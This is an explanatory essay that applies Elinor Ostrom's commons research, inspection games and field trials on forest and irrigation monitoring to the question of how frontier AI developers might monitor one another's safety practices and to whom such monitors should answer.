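# Peer monitoring among AI developers and the accountability of monitors

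## What does commons research say about who should monitor?

In peer monitoring, the users of a shared resource check on one another, either in person or through somebody they appoint. In artificial intelligence, this means that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, check each other's conduct on safety, directly or through a body they control. A monitor is accountable to the group that can demand reports from it, judge its work, and reward, discipline or replace it. Much of the evidence on peer monitoring and the accountability of monitors comes from commons research, the study of how people manage the fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation canals that they share.

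### Two herders and a pasture

In *Governing the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) defined a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system so large that keeping people out is costly, though not impossible. She distinguished the system, such as a fishing ground or a canal, from the units people take from it, such as tons of fish or water. Many farmers can share a canal, but the water one farmer spreads on a field is no longer available to the others.

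The book's opening chapter, *Reflections on the Commons*, illustrates this problem with two herders who share a meadow that can feed a certain number of animals for a season. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they like, they ruin the meadow and earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 unit and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever the other does (11 instead of 10, or 0 instead of a loss of 1). Two herders who each follow their own interest end up with nothing when they could have had 10 each.

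They could agree to stop at half, but each would still be tempted to break the agreement, because doing so gains the extra unit. Ostrom thought that promising to follow a rule was easy compared with keeping to it when tempted, which is when it matters whether anyone is watching.

### The fourth design principle

Many scholars before Ostrom had prescribed either state control or private ownership because they assumed the herders could not escape the trap by themselves. Ostrom looked for groups that had escaped it. She drew on histories of mountain pastures in Switzerland, village commons in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some with written rules more than five centuries old, and compared them with commons that had failed.

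In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalled spending weeks on the cases and the statistics without finding a specific rule that the successful cases shared. She did find more general features that recurred, and she described them as eight "design principles", conditions that help to explain why an institution lasts. She called the list speculative, was not yet willing to claim that the principles were necessary, and warned that her cases were not a random sample.

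The fourth principle concerns monitoring. Monitors, in Ostrom's wording, "actively audit CPR conditions and appropriator behavior", and they "are accountable to the appropriators or are the appropriators". (CPR is her abbreviation for a common-pool resource. An appropriator is anyone who draws on it, in plainer words a user.)

That sentence contains two claims. The first is that someone monitors the users and the state of the resource. The second is that the monitor is a user or is answerable to the users. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded the two claims separately in the later case studies and found support for both, with stronger support for the second.

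A commons can easily have monitors who answer to the wrong people. Ostrom described how governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had once managed. The state agencies wrote elaborate rules but hired too few foresters to enforce them, and paid those few so badly that many lived partly on bribes. Forests that were officially protected became, in practice, open to anyone.

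Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that make a closer comparison. The users of Jylachitti Forest hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulkhel Forest, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to cut too much by the end of the study. The pair is consistent with the principle, but who paid the guards may not explain the whole difference. The municipality at Dhulkhel had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always gathered, and villagers may have had little wish to see that rule enforced.

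By 2009, Ostrom had changed the wording to monitors who are "at least partially accountable to the users", which allows for a guard who also answers to someone else. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, the published version of her Nobel lecture, she divided the principle differently, into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource, and asked for accountable monitors in both jobs. The distinction is worth keeping because a guard can count everyone's cows correctly and still miss that the pasture is deteriorating.

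### Irrigators in Valencia, detectives in Japan

Around the Spanish city of Valencia, farmers have shared river water through common canals for at least 550 years and perhaps for nearly a thousand. When water is short, they take turns, usually from the head of the canal to the tail. Each farmer can take as much water as the crops need, so long as none is wasted, but a farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. Farmers therefore work near the canal as their turn approaches, where they can easily watch the neighbour who is irrigating. That neighbour would like to keep the water a little longer and the next farmer would like to start early, but each is there to stop the other.

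The farmers also pay for guards, called ditch-riders, who patrol the canals. A chief officer called the syndic appoints and oversees them. The farmers elect the syndic every two or three years, and only someone who owns and farms land on that canal can hold the post. A syndic who shares out the water unfairly can lose the job and the neighbours' respect. Anyone with a complaint against a farmer, a ditch-rider or the syndic can take it to a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral, in front of a crowd. The syndics of the canals are the judges, and the one whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision.

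Surviving records from Castellón, a nearby irrigation district with a similar organisation, show that officials issued 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest, so farmers still monitored each other even with hired guards. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser got the rest. Ostrom roughly estimated that farmers stole water at less than one percent of their opportunities, based on about 200 recorded thefts a year among about 1,000 households that each had some 25 chances to steal. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true rate was four times the recorded one, farmers would have left the water alone about 97 percent of the time.

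Fines were small, usually a few pennies, and varied with the gravity of the offence and probably with what the farmer could pay. A farmer caught cheating also suffered some humiliation, and the neighbours would remember. Ostrom thought that heavy fines would have done harm, because a farmer who normally kept the rules and broke one to save a crop would have resented them. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year appear in the book only once.

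The Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, relied more on specialists. They opened their mountain commons only on set days, and most hired "detectives" who rode out daily in pairs to look for intruders. In some places this was among the most respected jobs for a young man. Other villages rotated all eligible men through it, and one had no detectives and let anybody report a violation.

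A detective could settle a small offence on the spot by demanding cash and sake, and could keep both. The village took the illegal harvest and held the offender's tools and horses until the offender paid a fine. Penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's past conduct, up to ostracism and finally banishment. Commons researchers call such a scale graduated sanctions.

One detective in Hirano came upon a group of thirty intruders, including the heads of some leading households. They had gone in early to cut poles for their vegetable trellises because they thought the headman had set the opening date too late and they could lose their crop. The village still penalised them, but with a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. This is only an anecdote, but in it a monitor caught some of the village's most influential people and the village penalised them, though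 lightly.

In both places the guards depended on the people they watched. Ostrom noted that users could easily dismiss a slack guard and that they kept watching the guards and each other, so one negligent guard did not make the whole system fail.

### From canals to AI developers

In AI, the shared good is public safety, along with the trust that leads customers to use developers' products and governments to let them operate. The users of this good are the frontier developers. A breach is cutting corners on safety, for instance by shortening the tests on a new model to release it before a competitor does. Developers are then placed much like the two herders, because the company that cuts the corner keeps the whole benefit of the early release, but if something goes wrong, all developers share the harm through lost trust and stricter rules, including those that tested with care.

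Commons research fits AI development imperfectly. In the book's second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance in CPR situations*, Ostrom classed public security as a public good rather than a common-pool resource, since one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Trust is more like a common-pool resource, because one company's accident can use up trust that its rivals were relying on. Ostrom even listed the waste that a stream absorbs each year among the things people draw from a commons, and public tolerance of AI accidents may be a little like that, since it is also limited, shared, and easy to use up. The mismatch is only a limited problem for monitoring. People are tempted to let others bear the burden because it is hard to exclude anyone from the benefit, and this is true of both public goods and common-pool resources. Lessons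 about rationing units, such as turns at the water, carry over much less well.

Other writers have applied Ostrom's principles to AI with a different commons in mind. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with pooled inputs, such as training data or computing power, and interprets monitoring as the ability to audit where data came from, how models behave, and how much computing and energy they use. This leaves open who should do the auditing, and for whom. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats the principles more abstractly, as ways to curb destructive competition within a group.

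There are five main candidates:

- Rival developers can look for themselves, most directly through mutual evaluation, in which companies run their own safety tests on each other's models.
- An industry body is an organisation that developers set up, fund or govern in order to share information, set standards or check members.
- A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
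- An outside evaluator is a non-governmental organisation, independent in form, that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices.
- Employees of a developer see its work from the inside and can report what they see to managers, to the authorities or to the public.

Only rival developers and industry bodies clearly meet Ostrom's fourth principle as she first worded it, which requires monitors to be users or be accountable to users. Rival developers are users, and an industry body is roughly like a ditch-rider hired by the users of an irrigation system. Safety institutes answer to governments, outside evaluators answer to their boards and funders, and employees answer to only one user, the company that pays them.

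Three features of the AI industry strain the comparison. First, the users are few and rich. Ostrom's commons had between 50 and 15,000 people, most of them of modest means, and she excluded any group that could form a cartel and move the market price. Wealth need not be an obstacle, however. In *Self-Governance and Forest Resources*, Ostrom (1998) argued that better-off users can carry much of the burden of organising everyone else, provided that overuse hurts them as it hurts the others. Frontier developers need public trust, so that condition may hold. Second, small penalties look weaker in this industry. A token fine worked in Castellón on people who would meet the same neighbours at the canal next week, but a very large company would probably mind one less. Third, a guard whom the users can dismiss looks like a weaker model for AI, because when a handful of companies supply a monitor's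 whole budget, any one of them can threaten the monitor by withdrawing.

Secrecy is a second difficulty in applying this research to AI developers. Anyone nearby can see an open gate on a canal, and a Japanese detective who met a stranger on a closed mountain needed no further proof that a rule had been broken. AI developers train and test their models on computers that outsiders cannot inspect, and a rival who sees only the released product may be unable to tell whether its safety testing was thorough or hasty. Ostrom counted inexpensive and reliable indicators of a resource's condition among the circumstances that help users govern themselves. The closest comparison in her work to an AI company is probably a groundwater basin, whose users may have to pay geologists and engineers to learn what they are sharing.

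The third problem with applying this research to AI is that the harm from unsafe AI would fall mostly on people who are not developers. Ostrom chose cases in which users could do major harm to one another but not to outsiders. An irrigation monitor who answers to the irrigators therefore answers to most of the people a water thief could hurt, but a monitor who answered only to AI developers would have no duty to report to most of the people at risk.

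## Why would anyone bear the cost of watching a rival?

A farmer waiting beside a Valencian canal for a turn at the water can watch the neighbour with almost no extra effort. But an AI developer that wants to know whether a competitor tested its new model properly has to assign skilled people who could otherwise work on the developer's own models. If they find a breach and the competitor corrects it, every other developer benefits, including those that did no monitoring.

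Each developer therefore has a reason to leave the watching to others. Social scientists call this second-order free riding, which means benefiting from compliance while others do the monitoring and punishing. Ostrom quoted an example from the social theorist Jon Elster about a trade union that relies on its members to shun workers who refuse to join. Shunning a colleague is unpleasant, and the member who does it gets only a small share of the benefit, so a selfish member won't take part. The union could reward members who do the shunning, but then somebody has to provide the rewards, and each member has the same reason to leave that to others.

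Yet irrigators and villagers did watch each other, in some places for centuries. Ostrom concluded that watching must have burdened them less than theorists had assumed, or benefited them more, or both. A small game shows how much depends on the size of the burden and the benefit.

### The inspection game

The game has two players, a developer and a monitor. The developer decides whether to break a safety rule, and the monitor decides whether to inspect without knowing what the developer has done. The developer gains *g* by breaking the rule and loses *P* if caught. The monitor loses *c* by inspecting, detects any breach with probability *d*, and gains *r* if it catches one. This example uses *g* = 10, *P* = 50, *d* = 0.4, *c* = 1 and *r* = 10. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

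Neither player can settle on one course of action. If the monitor always inspects, the developer gains 10 from a breach but loses 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average, so it complies. But if the developer always complies, the monitor is spending resources on inspections that gain it nothing, so it stops. The developer then gains by breaking the rule, which gives the monitor a reason to inspect again. In the only equilibrium (a state in which neither player gains by changing course alone), each player chooses at random between its two options, with probabilities that leave the other player indifferent between its own two. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium.

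Let *p* be the share of the time that the monitor inspects. Breaking the rule then earns the developer *g − pdP* on average, and complying earns nothing. The two are equal when

*p = g/(dP)* = 10/(0.4 × 50) = 0.5.

Let *q* be the share of the time that the developer breaks the rule. Inspecting earns the monitor *qdr − c* on average, and staying at home earns nothing. These are equal when

*q = c/(dr)* = 1/(0.4 × 10) = 0.25.

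So the monitor inspects half the time and the developer breaks the rule a quarter of the time. Oddly, the second formula contains neither *g* nor *P*. The violation rate depends only on what an inspection costs the monitor, how reliably it detects violations, and what a catch is worth to it. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives the same result for inspectors who never miss a crime.

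| Change to the example | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Penalty *P* doubles to 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Detection chance *d* falls to 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reward *r* falls to 2 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the penalty makes each inspection deter twice as much, so the monitor can inspect half as often and still leave the developer indifferent between complying and breaking the rule. The monitor does less work, but the developer breaks the rule just as often. With poorer detection, the monitor has to inspect more and the developer still breaks the rule more often. When the monitor's reward for finding a breach falls to 2, inspecting a developer that is certain to be in breach brings in only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average and costs 1, so nobody inspects and the developer breaks the rule every time.

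The harm that a breach does to the monitor is part of *r* only if catching the breach prevents or repairs that harm. A developer might lose a great deal of public trust if a competitor's model caused an accident, but that gives it no reason to pay for an inspection that would only establish blame afterwards.

Ishikawa and Fontanari find that penalties can reduce crime. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy peers who did better, and found that chance eventually leads either every citizen or none to commit crime. The crime-free outcome is more likely when penalties are high or, surprisingly, barely larger than the gain from the crime, and least likely when they are in between. However, crime never returns once the last simulated criminal gives it up, because nobody is left to copy, whereas a company can think of cutting a corner without a competitor to imitate.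 This limits how well the simulation applies to frontier developers, even though it may seem the more relevant version because they are few.

A monitor can also make penalties count by committing itself to a rate of inspection. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) deals with an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, for instance to check for diversion of nuclear material. If the inspector can bind itself to its equilibrium rate of inspection, the other side acts legally as long as any visits remain. In the example above, a monitor bound to inspect slightly more than half the time would leave the developer no reason to break the rule. Doubling the penalty would then help, because inspecting a quarter of the time would be enough.

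However, a monitor that succeeds in this way never catches anybody and never earns *r*. Somebody therefore has to pay it for looking and hold it accountable by checking that it looked. A developer that inspects a competitor for its own benefit can stop whenever inspections seem a waste of money, while an employed inspector who stops can lose the job if the employer notices.

Breen and Tavoni's *Guards vs Vigilantes* compares the two arrangements for a shared resource: users who punish overuse themselves, and guards paid by a tax on the users. Guards can keep overuse at zero under a wider range of conditions than users can. They can also sustain a bad outcome in which every user takes too much and pays penalties too small to change anyone's behaviour. For AI, the equivalent would be an inspectorate that keeps finding breaches and collecting fines while developers treat the fines as a cost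 of doing business.

### Four rivals watching one developer

The game so far has only one monitor, so no monitor can free ride on another. Suppose instead that four rivals can inspect the developer, and each gains the full 10 if any of them catches a breach. Each inspects independently with probability *s*.

A given rival catches a breach with probability *ds*, so all four miss it with probability (1 − *ds*)⁴. The developer is indifferent when its expected loss equals its gain:

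50 × [1 − (1 − *ds*)⁴] = 10, so (1 − *ds*)⁴ = 0.8.

Taking the fourth root gives 1 − *ds* ≈ 0.946, and since *d* is 0.4, *s* is about 0.14.

A rival deciding whether to inspect knows that its effort matters only if the other three miss the breach. The chance of that is (1 − *ds*)³ ≈ 0.846. Inspecting is just worth its cost when

*q* × 0.4 × 10 × 0.846 = 1, so *q* ≈ 0.30.

Each rival inspects about 14 percent of the time, compared with half the time for a lone monitor, and violations rise from 25 to about 30 percent. The increase is fairly mild, and *q* never passes 0.3125 however many rivals there are, because every rival still collects the whole 10 from a catch. If the four had to share one prize of 10, each would get 2.5, and an inspection would at best break even (0.4 × 2.5 = 1), when the developer was certain to be in breach. The developer would therefore break the rule every time. The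 number of rivals matters less than whether each of them gains separately from a catch.

The same game has another equilibrium, in which one rival inspects half the time and the other three never do. Violations fall back to 25 percent. Each of the four gains 0.5 on average from the catches, but the inspections use up the inspecting rival's whole gain. None of the four would therefore volunteer to inspect, even though appointing one of them is safer for everyone than leaving the job open.

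With four rivals, penalties also regain some of their effect. Doubling *P* to 100 lowers the violation rate from about 30 to 27 percent, because each rival inspects less and so is less likely to duplicate another's work when it does inspect. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) made the general point in *Crime and Punishment*, a reply to the political scientist George Tsebelis. They showed that his claim that changing one player's payoffs leaves that player's own behaviour unchanged holds in some games but not others, depending on how the players are linked.

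The number of developers under inspection may matter less than the number of inspectors. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes an earlier model with several uncoordinated inspectors, in which adding or removing one inspected party does not change another's best strategy. That result assumes the inspected parties do not affect each other, which is hard to believe of companies racing to release similar products.

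### When the watchers can also steal

Irrigators who watch for water theft can also steal water themselves. Ostrom and Franz Weissing modeled this situation as a game in which irrigators choose whether to steal and whether to watch others for theft. Ostrom reports that the game has more than one equilibrium. The amount of stealing and watching depends on the number of irrigators, the cost of watching, the gain from stealing, the punishment, and the reward for catching a thief.

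Field data fit the idea that group size affects monitoring. *FAO's The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* reports a study from the Philippines, which Weissing and Ostrom had also used. About 80 percent of irrigation systems under 50 hectares had no formal guards, compared with 55 percent of those between 50 and 100 hectares and 30 percent of larger ones. Informal watching seems to be enough among a few neighbours, while bigger groups tend to hire guards. Farmers often kept patrolling their own canals even where guards also patrolled them.

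When the same people do both jobs, an inspection is useful even if it finds no violations. Ostrom thought that most irrigators were willing to follow the rules as long as most others did, and that nobody wanted to be the only one. An irrigator who walks the canal and finds everyone complying learns that it is safe to keep complying. In the inspection game, the monitor therefore gets a benefit *v* from every inspection, and the violation rate becomes *q = (c − v)/(dr)*. If *v* is 0.6, violations fall from 25 to 10 percent. If *v* is as large as the cost of inspecting, the monitor inspects all the time and violations stop. A developer deciding whether to spend two more months on testing would presumably put some effort into learning whether its competitors are doing the same.

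Monitors are also more lenient when they might break the rules themselves. Ostrom argued that irrigators impose modest penalties partly because they may need the same understanding one day. In one of the Japanese villages that McKean studied, almost everyone broke the rules of the commons during the depression of the 1930s, by sneaking in at night or cutting trees above the permitted size. Inspectors who saw it kept quiet because they sympathised and trusted that the trouble was temporary and that the commons could withstand it. They were apparently right, but they knew the forest well and it belonged to them. AI developers who excused each other's shortcuts during a hard commercial year would be judging a risk that they understand less well and that other people would share.

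Another village, Shiwa, took the opposite course in a severe drought. The temptation to break the dikes and take water was so strong that the village could not trust even its guards. All the adult men therefore patrolled together every night until the emergency ended. Ostrom cited the case to show that a group may need everyone to comply when a single breach can do great damage. For the gravest AI risks, Shiwa looks like a better model than a canal where people steal a little water each year.

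### Neighbours who cosign a loan

A bank that lends to small farmers has trouble finding out what they do with the money, but their neighbours can often see. Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, worked out how a lender could use that knowledge. Borrowers in the model choose between a safe project and a risky one that pays more if it succeeds. If a project fails, the borrower repays nothing, so the lender bears much of the cost of risk-taking.

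In a hypothetical example of the problem, a farmer borrows 100 and owes 110, but repays only if the project succeeds. A safe project yields 200 nine times in ten, for an average of 180. A risky one yields 280 half the time, for an average of 140. But after loan repayments, the farmer makes an average of 0.9 × 90 = 81 from the safe project and 0.5 × 170 = 85 from the risky one, and so picks the risky one.

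Now suppose two neighbours cosign each other's loans, each promising to pay 40 if the other's project fails and their own succeeds. If both choose the safe project, each pays 9 percent of the time, which costs 3.6 on average and leaves 77.4. If both choose the risky one, each pays 25 percent of the time, which costs 10 on average and leaves 75. The pair now prefer the safe project. Cosigning exposes them to each other's bad luck, and the lender compensates them with a larger loan or a lower interest rate. Stiglitz proved that, for small amounts of liability, the borrowers are better off overall.

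Stiglitz assumed in this model that the two neighbours would choose a project together, and that if they chose the risky one, they would agree not to tell the lender. The agreement would hold because a neighbour who reported the other would be reported in return. The lending arrangement works only because the lender makes the neighbours jointly liable, so that the risky project is unattractive to them as a pair. Without joint liability, their close acquaintance would help them hide the risk.

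Two AI developers share an interest in being careful if an accident at either one would badly hurt both. But if most of the damage would fall on the public, both have reason to keep quiet about each other's shortcuts.

Stiglitz's practical example was the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lent about 70 dollars at a time to self-formed groups of roughly five farmers. Members were responsible for each other's loans, and nobody else could borrow until the existing loans were repaid. About 2 percent of loans defaulted, compared with 60 to 70 percent at some other lenders, though the lenders may have differed in other ways too. Stiglitz thought small groups were important because in a large one each member would rather let somebody else do the watching and face the resentment for reporting an offender.

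Stiglitz also expected the safest borrowers to group together, then the next safest, until the riskiest had only each other. A voluntary club of AI developers could sort itself the same way, with careful companies watching one another.

The model assumes that neighbours can learn about each other with almost no effort. Rival developers have part of this advantage, since their staff do similar work and know what a thorough test looks like. But they don't work in each other's offices, and their expertise is of little use if they can't see the evidence.

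### A rival's reasons to look, and to keep quiet

The most obvious reason for a developer to watch its competitors is that they share a reputation, but this is probably a weak incentive. Every developer benefits when the industry behaves well, so each can wait for another to act. Exposing a breach can also damage the reputation the developer wanted to protect, which makes raising it privately more attractive than reporting it publicly.

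Fear of being undercut is a stronger reason. A developer that tests for two extra months loses customers to one that doesn't, so it gains directly if the competitor has to test properly too. A developer that exposes a competitor's carelessness may also win the competitor's customers, but a false or exaggerated accusation might win them too. The FAO text warns that people who detect violations may protect their friends and harass their rivals.

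Fear of retaliation, on the other hand, discourages monitoring. If a catch is worth 10 to the monitor but the offender's retaliation would take away 8, the net reward is 2, and inspections stop, as in the table. The FAO text adds that a witness may face the offender's anger without knowing whether the report will lead to any punishment.

Developers may also share an interest in lax monitoring. If two of them have each caught the other in a breach and both report it, each gains 10 for reporting and loses 50 to the penalty, so both do better by staying silent. A higher penalty makes silence more valuable. A monitor with no breaches of its own could still take a bribe, since any payment between 10 and 50 leaves both sides better off than a report. The offender would still lose the amount of the bribe, while developers who stay silent about each other lose nothing.

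### What the games leave out

None of these games includes a player who represents the public. A violation rate of 25 percent is an equilibrium between the developer and the monitor, and it may be far too high for the people who live with the consequences. The inspection game also assumes that the rule is clear, that inspections never produce false alarms, and that a penalty automatically follows detection. A developer that finds a fault in a competitor's testing has no power to fine that competitor, so someone else has to impose the penalty *P*, or customers have to impose it by leaving.

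The gain from a breach is also fixed in the game, although in a race it probably grows when competitors are cutting corners. The chance of detection, *d*, is fixed as well, which may be the most misleading assumption for AI. A developer decides which of its models and records a competitor may see, so it has considerable control over *d*. In the example, it only has to push *d* below 0.2 to make the expected penalty smaller than the gain. It then breaks the rule every time, however often the monitor inspects.

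## Does monitoring by users work in forests, fisheries and irrigation systems?

We need field evidence to tell whether monitoring has protected any forests or canals, because a game can only show when monitoring should deter cheating. Cox and colleagues reviewed much of that evidence. They examined 91 studies published after *Governing the Commons* and drew 77 cases from the more detailed ones. Each case concerned one or more communities that managed a resource together.

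### Twenty-seven successes and one failure

Cox and colleagues coded a case as a success if its original author reported good long-term management, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. They then coded whether the case met each of Ostrom's principles, and left a blank where the author was silent or unclear. The table shows their counts for the two halves of the monitoring principle.

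| Condition | Successful cases | Failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors present | 32 | 10 |
| No monitors | 3 | 18 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 | 1 |
| Monitors do not answer to users | 2 | 8 |

Communities with monitors succeeded in 76 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for communities without them. 27 of 28 cases succeeded when the monitors answered to the users, compared with 2 of 10 when they did not. The reviewers calculated phi, a measure of association that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. Phi with success was 0.59 for the presence of monitors and 0.79 for their accountability, the highest of the eleven conditions the reviewers tested.

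Ten communities failed even though they had monitors. These presumably include the eight failed communities whose monitors were unaccountable, so a lack of accountability may help explain why monitoring was not enough.

The result for accountability rests on only 38 cases, nine of them failures. If the reviewers had found five more failures with accountable monitors, the success rate would have dropped from 96 to 82 percent, still far above the 20 percent in cases without accountable monitors. An earlier version of the review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), covered 112 studies and also found stronger support for accountability (49 cases for and 5 against) than for the presence of monitors (54 for and 10 against), though the gap was narrower.

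Researchers who knew Ostrom's principles may also have looked harder for accountable monitors in places that were doing well. Sixty of the 91 studies explicitly set out to evaluate the principles. However, the other 31 supported the principles as a whole slightly more strongly, averaging 3.97 on a five-point scale compared with 3.60, a difference that could be due to chance. Support was also similar in irrigation (3.92), fisheries (3.88) and forests (3.67).

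### Enforcement in 178 forest groups

Before they published *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005), Gibson, Williams and Ostrom released a preliminary analysis of 178 groups of forest users in about a dozen countries. They recorded how regularly each group monitored compliance with its rules and punished offenders, from never to all year round, and asked users how their forest's condition was changing.

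In one comparison of 138 groups, 60 percent of those that frequently enforced their rules had a forest in good condition, compared with 28 percent of those that rarely or never did. Frequent enforcement went with better forests whether or not members did much else together, and cooperation without enforcement apparently did little for the forest. Among groups with little other cooperation, the figures were 62 and 32 percent, and among groups with a lot of it, they were 58 and 21 percent.

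The other results were less clear. Among groups with officials and regular meetings, 65 percent of frequent enforcers and 56 percent of the rest had good forests, a difference that could easily be chance. In a regression that considered all the factors together, using the 71 groups with complete data, no factor was statistically significant, though enforcement came closest (p = 0.13). The measure of enforcement also combined monitoring with punishment, so it can't show what monitoring achieves by itself. The people who judged the forests also used them.

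Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everybody, to identify conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and survey answers indicated that monitoring was a key way these members got others to cooperate.

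This is a partial answer to second-order free riding. Some people seem willing to take on the burden of monitoring because they want to cooperate and don't want others to exploit them. It is much less clear that a company would do the same, because its managers have to justify the expense to investors.

### When monitoring does nothing and looks effective

All these studies compare groups that decided for themselves how much to monitor. Groups that are good at cooperating may both monitor more and look after their forests better, even if the monitoring has no effect.

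Differences in trust between villages could produce a gap like the one Gibson and colleagues found, even if monitoring had no effect. Suppose that monitoring does nothing in any of 100 villages, and that people trust each other in 50 of them. Of these 50, 80 percent appoint monitors and 80 percent keep their forest healthy. In the other 50, where people are at odds, both figures are 20 percent. The villages with monitors are then 40 trusting ones, of which 32 have healthy forests, and 10 divided ones, of which 2 do. So 68 percent of monitored villages have healthy forests, compared with 32 percent of unmonitored ones, which is a slightly larger gap than the study found.

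Monitoring can also appear less effective than it is. In a statistical study of 95 community-managed forests in India, described by Cox and colleagues, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with a guard were in worse condition than those without. They concluded that villagers tended to hire guards once their forest was already in poor condition.

The evidence may also overrepresent systems that survived. Researchers can read the records of fines and court cases from an irrigation system that has lasted five centuries and interview its users, but a system that farmers abandoned after ten years may leave almost nothing to study. Researchers are therefore likely to miss many failures, including some in which users monitored each other diligently.

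### Monitors by lottery

Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) addressed selection bias by assigning monitoring at random in coordinated trials across 747 communities in six countries (*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*).

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with new monitoring | Communities without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
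| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution from residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

Local monitors were trained and paid, and reported what they found to their neighbours for 12 to 15 months. In most of the countries they also reported to a body that managed the resource. Across the six trials, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource, and users became somewhat better informed and more satisfied. Purohit, in a policy brief of the same title, adds that monitoring did not consistently affect people's willingness to protect the resource, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

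The trial in Peru had the clearest benefit for forests. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) evaluates a programme that gave indigenous communities satellite warnings of tree loss and paid people to patrol. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021), communities in the programme lost 8.4 fewer hectares of tree cover on average than those outside it in the first year, and 3.3 fewer in the second. But the main threat there came from outsiders, so the patrols were mostly protecting the forest from them rather than from community members.

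The Ugandan trial is closer to peer monitoring, because the villagers themselves were cutting too much. For *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (2021), Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink chose 110 villages where most of Ostrom's other principles already held at least in part. Outsiders already monitored the forest at least weekly in three-quarters of the villages, but villagers volunteered to monitor it in only 8 percent. Adding monitors from the community therefore came close to isolating the second half of the monitoring principle.

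Six people in each selected village walked set paths into the forest every month and recorded felled trees, cut branches, grazing and charcoal-making. They presented the results at a village meeting and on a poster. Villagers learned more about their forest, but overall they used it about as much as before. The estimated effects on forest use were under a tenth of a standard deviation and not statistically significant.

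Satellite images suggested that some villagers had moved their cutting elsewhere. Each village with monitors saved about 450 square metres of forest in the monitored area, although this estimate is fragile. It lost an extra 12,600 square metres in areas where monitors rarely or never went. In a University of Exeter statement, Eisenbarth suggested that monitoring might work better if it covered more ground or if people could not predict which parts of the forest were unwatched. Like these villagers, an AI developer could take care with the models that rivals test and cut corners on those it uses only internally.

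Many communities in Brazil hardly monitored, while in the other five countries at least 80 percent of the communities kept monitoring in every quarter of the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* links the low uptake partly to the difficulty of coordinating people where groundwater is hard to observe and measure. Purohit also mentions that some communities could not use the instruments and that local partners were less present than in other countries.

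These trials test whether an outside organisation can introduce useful monitoring within about a year. They provide less evidence about monitoring that users invented themselves and refined over generations, as in Valencia. More time and support may still not be enough. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) reports on a randomised four-year programme in Namibia that helped communities manage their cattle and pastures together. Eight of thirteen measures of people's attitudes and behaviour improved, but the pastures did not recover.

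### Answerable to members or to the government

The six-country trials randomised whether community monitoring took place, but not whom the monitors answered to. *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management* (Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing accountability. It reports an experiment on group leaders, who organise and join the patrols, in an Ethiopian forest programme with 132 user groups of up to 30 members each.

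The researchers randomly assigned groups to keep their existing arrangements or to receive one of three kinds of extra monitoring. In the first, members learned to monitor the forest and judge their leader's performance, and could vote a bad leader out by secret ballot. In the second, government officials did the monitoring and removed the worst leaders. In the third, officials did the monitoring and rewarded the best leaders with a solar panel worth 60 dollars.

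Monitoring by members had no effect on the forests, but monitoring by officials improved them. Leaders who faced official scrutiny worked harder, and members followed their example. The leaders usually belonged to the local elite, and some members may not have dared to challenge them even with a secret ballot.

This result casts some doubt on the second half of Ostrom's principle, which the case studies strongly supported. The experiment covered only one area and tested the accountability of leaders rather than hired guards, but it shows that a formal power to dismiss someone may be of little use when that person is more powerful than the people who hold it. Smaller AI developers in an industry body could have the same difficulty with its largest funder.

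### Where users' monitoring holds up

Several conditions recur in the successful cases. The first is that users can easily see what others are doing. Cox and colleagues describe an irrigation system in Peru whose farmers water one section of land completely before moving on to the next. This pattern saves water, and it also lets everybody know where the water should be, so monitoring takes very little effort.

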